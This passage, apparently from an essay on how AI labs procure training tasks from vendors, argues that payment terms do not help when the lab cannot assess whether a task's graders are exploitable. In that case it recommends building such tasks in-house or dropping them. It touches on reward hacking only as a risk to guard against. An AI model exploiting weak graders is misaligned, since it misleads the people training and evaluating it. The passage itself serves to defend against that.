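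None of these payment terms helps if the lab can't judge a task's graders at all and the vendor has no reason of its own to make them hard to exploit. In that case, the lab would do better to build such tasks itself, with people whose work it can understand, or to leave them out of training.
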